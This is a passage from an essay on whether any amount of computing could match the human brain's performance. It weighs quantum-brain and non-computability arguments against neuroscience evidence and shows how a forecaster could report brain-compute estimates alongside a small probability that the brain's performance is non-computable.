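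These agents still sometimes misjudge what matters, and people usually set their goals. Jaeger argues in another paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be. He may be right if a proper agent must have goals that arise from its own survival. But a compute estimate concerns how well a system performs a task, wherever its goals come from.

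### Uses that nobody can list in advance

An affordance is something that an object allows a particular creature to do. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a mouse can hide behind and an insect can land on. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that nobody can treat affordances as a mathematical set. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), they conclude that no theory based on sets could deduce how life will evolve.

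Nobody can write down every use of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door shut, and new situations will create new uses. Without a complete list of possibilities, nobody can give each one a probability or prove which will happen.

*Emergence of Organisms* illustrates the idea with floor-sweeping robots whose charging sockets happen to be near bumps on the floor. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that exactly fits the bumps. The dent helps it find the sockets faster, a use that no designer planned.

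However, a program can produce something without having a list that includes it. A simulation of the sweeping robots would need the shapes of the objects, the strength of the metal and the laws of motion, but not an entry for "dents that help to find sockets". If a simulated robot hit the obstacle in the right way, it would get the dent, and the dent would fit the bumps. A simulation that treated the metal as perfectly rigid would miss this, so the example shows the danger of leaving out too much detail, but it does not show that the process is non-computable.

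Robots can also discover uses for objects by trying things out. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would learn from experience which actions go with which sensations, and use these memories to recognise what an unfamiliar object is good for. The paper does not demonstrate the design, but nothing in Kauffman and Roli's argument rules it out. Their conclusion is about predicting evolution, which people cannot do either, so a machine does not need to do it to be as capable as a person.

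### Whether a machine needs a model of the mind

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a more sweeping conclusion in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence only if they had an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence. That system, the human brain and body, is a complex system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, keeps changing and behaves differently in different contexts. Its past behaviour is therefore not a representative sample of its future behaviour, so they conclude that neither equations nor machine learning can provide the model.

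Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict in detail what such a system will do. Two friends can't predict where their conversation will be in an hour, but they can take part in it without a mathematical model of each other's brains. Landgrebe and Smith's argument also depends on the premise that a machine has to model the whole system before it can perform as well as the system does.

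Landgrebe and Smith used conversation as one of their main examples of what machines would not master. Language models now converse fluently on a very wide range of subjects, including ones that their training data did not cover. Engineers achieved this by training networks on what people had written, without an adequate mathematical model of the human brain. AI proofs of famous conjectures are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because mathematics has fixed rules and they expected machines to do well in such settings. Open-ended work is a fairer test. AI agents are still uneven at it, but they already do much more than the argument suggests they should.

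## Why most neuroscientists reject the claims, and how compute estimates treat them

Most of the direct evidence about expert opinion comes from people who study consciousness. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) asked attendees of a specialist conference in 2018 or 2019 to rate ten theories of consciousness. Of the 166 consciousness researchers in the sample, 14.3% called quantum theories promising and 53.9% called them not promising. The rest were neutral.

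Quantum theories therefore had the lowest share of favourable answers. Predictive processing, which treats perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, had the highest, at 61.3%. Three less familiar theories scored only slightly higher than quantum theories, at 14.4% to 16.8%, but many people were neutral about those, whereas most people actively rejected quantum theories.

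The figures have some limits. Francken and colleagues did not define "promising", and they put all quantum theories under one heading, so a respondent who favored Fisher's nuclear spin theory but disliked Orch OR could not say so. The respondents chose to take part, and about 39% were graduate students. They rated explanations of consciousness and were not asked whether neurons perform quantum computations or whether a computer could do what a brain does.

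The evidence about neuroscientists in general is less direct, because few of them work on consciousness. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) report in *Consciousness science* that 92 abstracts at the Society for Neuroscience's 2023 meeting included the word "consciousness", while 7,237 included "brain". The best account of the wider field's view may come from Jedlicka (2017), who disagrees with it. *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* argues that quantum events could matter in neurons, but says that most scientists accept the two standard objections. One is that neurons and their signalling molecules are so large that quantum fluctuations average out, and the other is decoherence.

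### How reviews treat quantum theories

Recent reviews of consciousness science mostly leave out quantum theories. Cleeremans and colleagues survey the leading theories and discuss global workspace theory, higher-order theories, integrated information theory, and predictive and recurrent processing. Supporters of the same five approaches debated publicly in 2022, and Mudrik and colleagues (2025) wrote up the debate in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*.

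This is weak evidence against quantum theories, since Mudrik and colleagues say that the five do not represent the whole field. Broader reviews include quantum theories. Kuhn's *A landscape of consciousness* (2024) gives them their own category. Scientific American's *Your guide to 29 wildly different theories of consciousness* describes a review of 68 theoretical articles from 2007 to 2017, and lists quantum theories alongside global workspace theory (nine articles) and integrated information theory (eight). So people do write about quantum theories, but the theories lack a place in the mainstream programme of brain experiments.

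### Wings, chips and spindle neurons

Litt, Eliasmith and their co-authors gave the fullest statement of the case against a quantum brain in 2006. They cite decoherence and the narrow range of problems that quantum computers are good at, and they also argue that explaining how the brain works does not require quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanical bonds between atoms hold a feather together, but someone who wants to know how birds fly needs the wing's shape, stiffness and strength, and can ignore the bonds.

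Litt and colleagues make the same point about digital computers. Electrons move through a transistor according to quantum mechanics, and engineers design the transistor so that individual quantum events do not change its output. A programmer can therefore describe everything the chip computes in terms of 0s and 1s. They think patterns of neural firing play a similar role in the brain.

The comparison refutes the argument that the brain must be a quantum computer because its chemistry is quantum mechanical. It can't show that the brain is like an ordinary chip, because a quantum computer is also made of atoms, and describing it in 0s and 1s would miss what it does. Litt and colleagues accept this. They say atomic bonds would belong in an explanation of flight if the bonds alone produced some feature that birds need to fly, and that nobody has found an equivalent in the brain.

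Another of their objections is that microtubules are too common, since other animals and plants have them too. If microtubules do the brain's most important computing, a defender should be able to explain why people can do things that other animals and plants cannot. The philosopher Patricia Churchland complained that quantum coherence in microtubules explained about as much as "pixie dust in the synapses". Conventional neuroscience at least offers candidate explanations. Litt and colleagues point to spindle neurons, unusually large cells that are active in tasks involving self-control and noticing one's own errors. At the time, biologists knew of them only in humans and great apes. They have since been found in whales, elephants and some monkeys, which weakens the example, but this kind of explanation can at least be tested against evidence.

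They also doubt that evolution would have produced quantum error correction. A classical system can protect a bit by keeping several copies and taking the majority value, but the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown qubit. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information over several entangled qubits and checks them jointly for errors. Litt and colleagues quote Subhash Kak, who supports the idea of a quantum brain, as admitting that the known methods "work under very artificial and unrealistic assumptions". Evolution has produced some very contrived machinery, so the argument is only that quantum error correction is unlikely to have evolved. It is stronger when combined with the lack of any task for which an animal would need quantum computation.

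Their treatment of anaesthesia is less convincing now. They thought research on ion channels had replaced Hameroff's account, but researchers still disagree about how many targets anaesthetics have and which matter most. They say it is up to defenders of a quantum brain to find something ordinary neural computation cannot explain, but they don't claim to have proved the idea impossible.

### What ordinary models already predict

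Neuroscientists have a further reason to be content with classical physics, which is that it works well for the parts of the brain they can measure. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of how a spike forms in the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Its main equation is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current that an experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance for one of these currents, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The numbers m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels have opened. Each of the three has its own equation, which Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to measurements of the currents at fixed voltages.

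They then used the equations, which involve no quantum superposition, to calculate how fast a spike should travel. They had not fitted the equations to this speed. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

The barn owl is a harder case, because it has some of the most precise timing known in any nervous system. It locates a sound by comparing, to within microseconds, when the sound reaches each ear. Classical parts can do this too. Nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals by different amounts, and certain neurons fire most when the signals from both ears arrive together. Litt and colleagues note that even microsecond timing is far slower than the proposed quantum effects. A microsecond is ten million times longer than Tegmark's estimate of how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule.

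None of this amounts to a working model of a human brain, and a good account of a squid's nerve fibre doesn't explain how people prove theorems. But a quantum theory still has to improve on models that already make accurate predictions.

Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, asked whether any scope was left for quantum computation. Jedlicka quotes their argument at length. A spike and the chemical signal at a synapse each involve thousands of ions or molecules, and either process would destroy a coherent quantum state. So neurons that communicate by spikes can exchange only classical information.

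If that is right, spikes cannot link the qubits in different neurons into one large entangled state. Each neuron would have its own group of entangled qubits, and simulating them would take comparatively little computing power. A defender who wants entanglement between neurons needs another connection between cells, such as gap junctions in Orch OR or drifting phosphate clusters in Fisher's theory. Either way, the defender still has to find qubits that a neuron can control and that decohere slowly enough, and then a mental task that needs them.

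Lifeboat Foundation's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* reports that most scientists, including Koch, are sceptical because there is little evidence, but that Koch is working with researchers at Google Quantum AI on how quantum mechanics might shape consciousness.

### What defenders say is missing

Defenders of Orch OR do not usually deny that neurons compute in the ordinary way. Hameroff's 2007 paper, *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, argues that the brain does both kinds of computing. The quantum computation is supposed to happen in webs of dendrites connected by gap junctions, and to produce consciousness. Hameroff links it to gamma synchrony, the collective oscillation of large groups of neurons at around 40 cycles per second.

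Synchrony between neurons is real, but it does not need a quantum explanation. The neuroscientist Nikolay Kukushkin, in *Quantum Entanglement / Consciousness*, answers the claim that it requires entanglement by pointing out that neurons which excite and inhibit one another will synchronize anyway. Cleeremans and colleagues say that substantial evidence has put the idea of a unique connection between consciousness and gamma rhythms of 40 cycles per second out of favour. That removes much of the reason for the 25-millisecond conscious moment in Orch OR, which Hameroff and Penrose chose to match those rhythms.

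The defenders' better point is that nobody has explained why brain activity feels like anything. Many specialists agree. In the survey by Francken and colleagues, 67.5% thought that an account of everything consciousness does would still leave something out. But only 14.3% found quantum theories promising, so at most about a fifth of those who saw a gap could have been among them. It's also hard to see how quantum mechanics would fill the gap, since it is as puzzling that a collapsing superposition should feel like something as that a pattern of spikes should.

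Jedlicka's defence is more modest and draws on more biology. He accepts that the nervous system very probably cannot sustain large-scale superposition or entanglement, but he points to evidence of quantum effects in single proteins, including the light-sensitive rhodopsin in the eye and a protein that may help birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. He adds that the brain may amplify small events, as some evidence suggests that its networks operate near a critical point between order and disorder, where a disturbance to one neuron occasionally sets off an avalanche of activity in many others. Koch has conceded that nobody can rule out chaos amplifying quantum fluctuations enough to affect a person's choices.

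Jedlicka suggests that this could increase the brain's computing power, but Jeffrey Satinover, the physicist he quotes in support, makes a weaker claim. Satinover thinks quantum dynamics affects which of many possible solutions the brain settles on, but doesn't produce solutions that would be classically impossible. A simulation can make that kind of selection with random numbers.

A newer proposal does not rely on long-lived superpositions. Discover Magazine reports that the researcher Pusuluk agrees with Tegmark that quantum states in the brain disappear almost at once, but is interested in the classical correlation between particles that they leave behind. This correlation might still influence how quickly a cell settles after a disturbance. If this affected firing, a model of a neuron might need some extra chemistry, but a conventional computer could represent the correlation because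 it is classical.

### Feeling and doing

Arguments about quantum theories often switch between what consciousness feels like and what it enables people to do. Cleeremans and colleagues distinguish the two. A cocktail's bitterness and sweetness are part of the feeling. Consciousness also enables the drinker to report the taste, remember it and order another.

Consciousness can affect a compute estimate only through its effects on what the brain does. If quantum events in microtubules produced experience without changing which neurons fire, the estimate would not change. For the same reason, the estimate does not depend on the survey respondents' views about machine consciousness, which 67.1% thought possible now or in the future.

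Penrose does not accept this separation. He holds that real understanding requires consciousness, and that understanding lets mathematicians do things no computer can do. This claim about performance means his theory would affect the estimate, and it also makes the theory easier to test. Each time a computer does something that was supposed to require understanding, a defender can say that the task never needed consciousness, which shrinks the set of tasks the theory covers. Otherwise, the defender has to give up the claim about performance and keep only the claim about experience, but then the theory no longer matters to the estimate.

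### What estimators assume

Carlsmith assumes without argument, in the opening sentence of the 2020 report, that a powerful enough computer could match the brain. The estimate requires only that some amount of computing would produce the same performance as the brain. It does not depend on the brain working like a computer, or on neurons doing anything that resembles floating point arithmetic.

Carlsmith's expert interviews do not test that premise. He warns that his way of finding experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Someone who thought no computer could do what the brain does would also have had little reason to help him decide between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

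Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap states its assumptions more explicitly. It lists computability separately from "scale separation", the assumption that a simulation can leave out details below some level and still behave like the brain. This distinction is useful because different theories conflict with different assumptions. If Penrose's theory were right, the computability assumption would be false. A brain that ran on ordinary quantum mechanics would be computable, but if neurons relied on large entangled states, a simulation might have to include details that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to ignore.

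Later advocates of brain emulation have tended to rely on the critics. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, has published summaries of the papers by Koch and Hepp and by Litt and colleagues.

Setting the question aside like this is reasonable, as long as the assumption is stated openly. An estimate that assumes the brain's work is computable gives the amount of computing that would be enough, if any amount would. Someone who doubts that assumption can still use the estimate, but has to allow for the chance that no amount would be enough.

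### A forecaster with a 1% doubt

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that no amount of computing would match the brain's performance. If some amount would, her estimate of the amount needed follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^15 FLOP/s, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. This gives about a 2% chance that the amount needed is above 10^21 FLOP/s, which is compatible with Carlsmith's "under 10%".

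She could try to combine everything into one distribution, with the 1% sitting at infinity. If F(x) is the chance that x FLOP/s is enough given computability, the overall chance is

0.99 × F(x)

The median is the point where this equals one half, so F(x) has to be 0.505 instead of 0.5. Here is what happens to the usual summaries:

| Summary | Assuming computability | With the 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|
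| Median | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 95th percentile | 9 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| 99th percentile | 10^22 | No finite value |
| Mean | 2 × 10^25 | Infinite |

The median barely moves, but the mean becomes infinite, and it would still be infinite if her doubt were one in a billion. Replacing infinity with a very large number doesn't help, because the mean is then about a hundredth of whatever number she picks. If she picks 10^30, the mean is about 10^28, and if she picks 10^50, it is about 10^48.

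The mean was a poor summary even before she added the doubt, because the range is so wide that a few enormous values largely determine the mean. She is more than 99.9% sure that the true requirement is lower than the mean.

It would be clearer to report two things. If the brain's performance is computable, her median is 10^15 FLOP/s, and she is 95% confident that 10^20 would be enough. Separately, she thinks there is a 1% chance that it isn't computable. Anyone who needs the chance that a particular machine is powerful enough can multiply. For a machine with 10^18 FLOP/s, the chance is 84% given computability and 83% overall. (Both figures assume the right software, which may be much harder to get.)

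The brain might contain a non-computable process that makes no difference to the tasks she cares about, so the 1% should be the chance that a non-computable process exists and stops computers from matching people at those tasks. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the process exists, and a 20% chance that it would stop computers if it exists, the result is 5% × 20%, or 1%. She can't take this number from the survey, because the 14.3% who found quantum theories promising were not giving a probability, and many quantum theories involve nothing non-computable.

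The median changes more if her doubt is large. With a 10% chance of non-computability it rises to 2.6 × 10^15, and with a 30% chance it rises to 5 × 10^16. At 50% or more there is no finite median. Someone who agrees with Penrose should say that the estimate doesn't apply, rather than offer a bigger one.

Keeping the numbers apart also makes them easier to revise. A new count of synapses would change only the 10^15, while a computer's success at a task that was supposed to be beyond computers would change only the 1%. Suppose she had given such a success an 80% chance if the brain's performance is computable and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, seeing it happen should reduce her 1% to about 0.25%.

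A forecaster should list quantum computing in the brain separately. Directly simulating a brain that depends on 300 entangled qubits, with no classical shortcut, would take about 3 × 10^94 FLOP/s. If she gave this case a 1% chance, it would make the mean of her forecast almost as useless as an infinite requirement would, but hardly change the median. A quantum computer might be enough in this case, so she should state the requirement in qubits and quantum operations, along with its probability.
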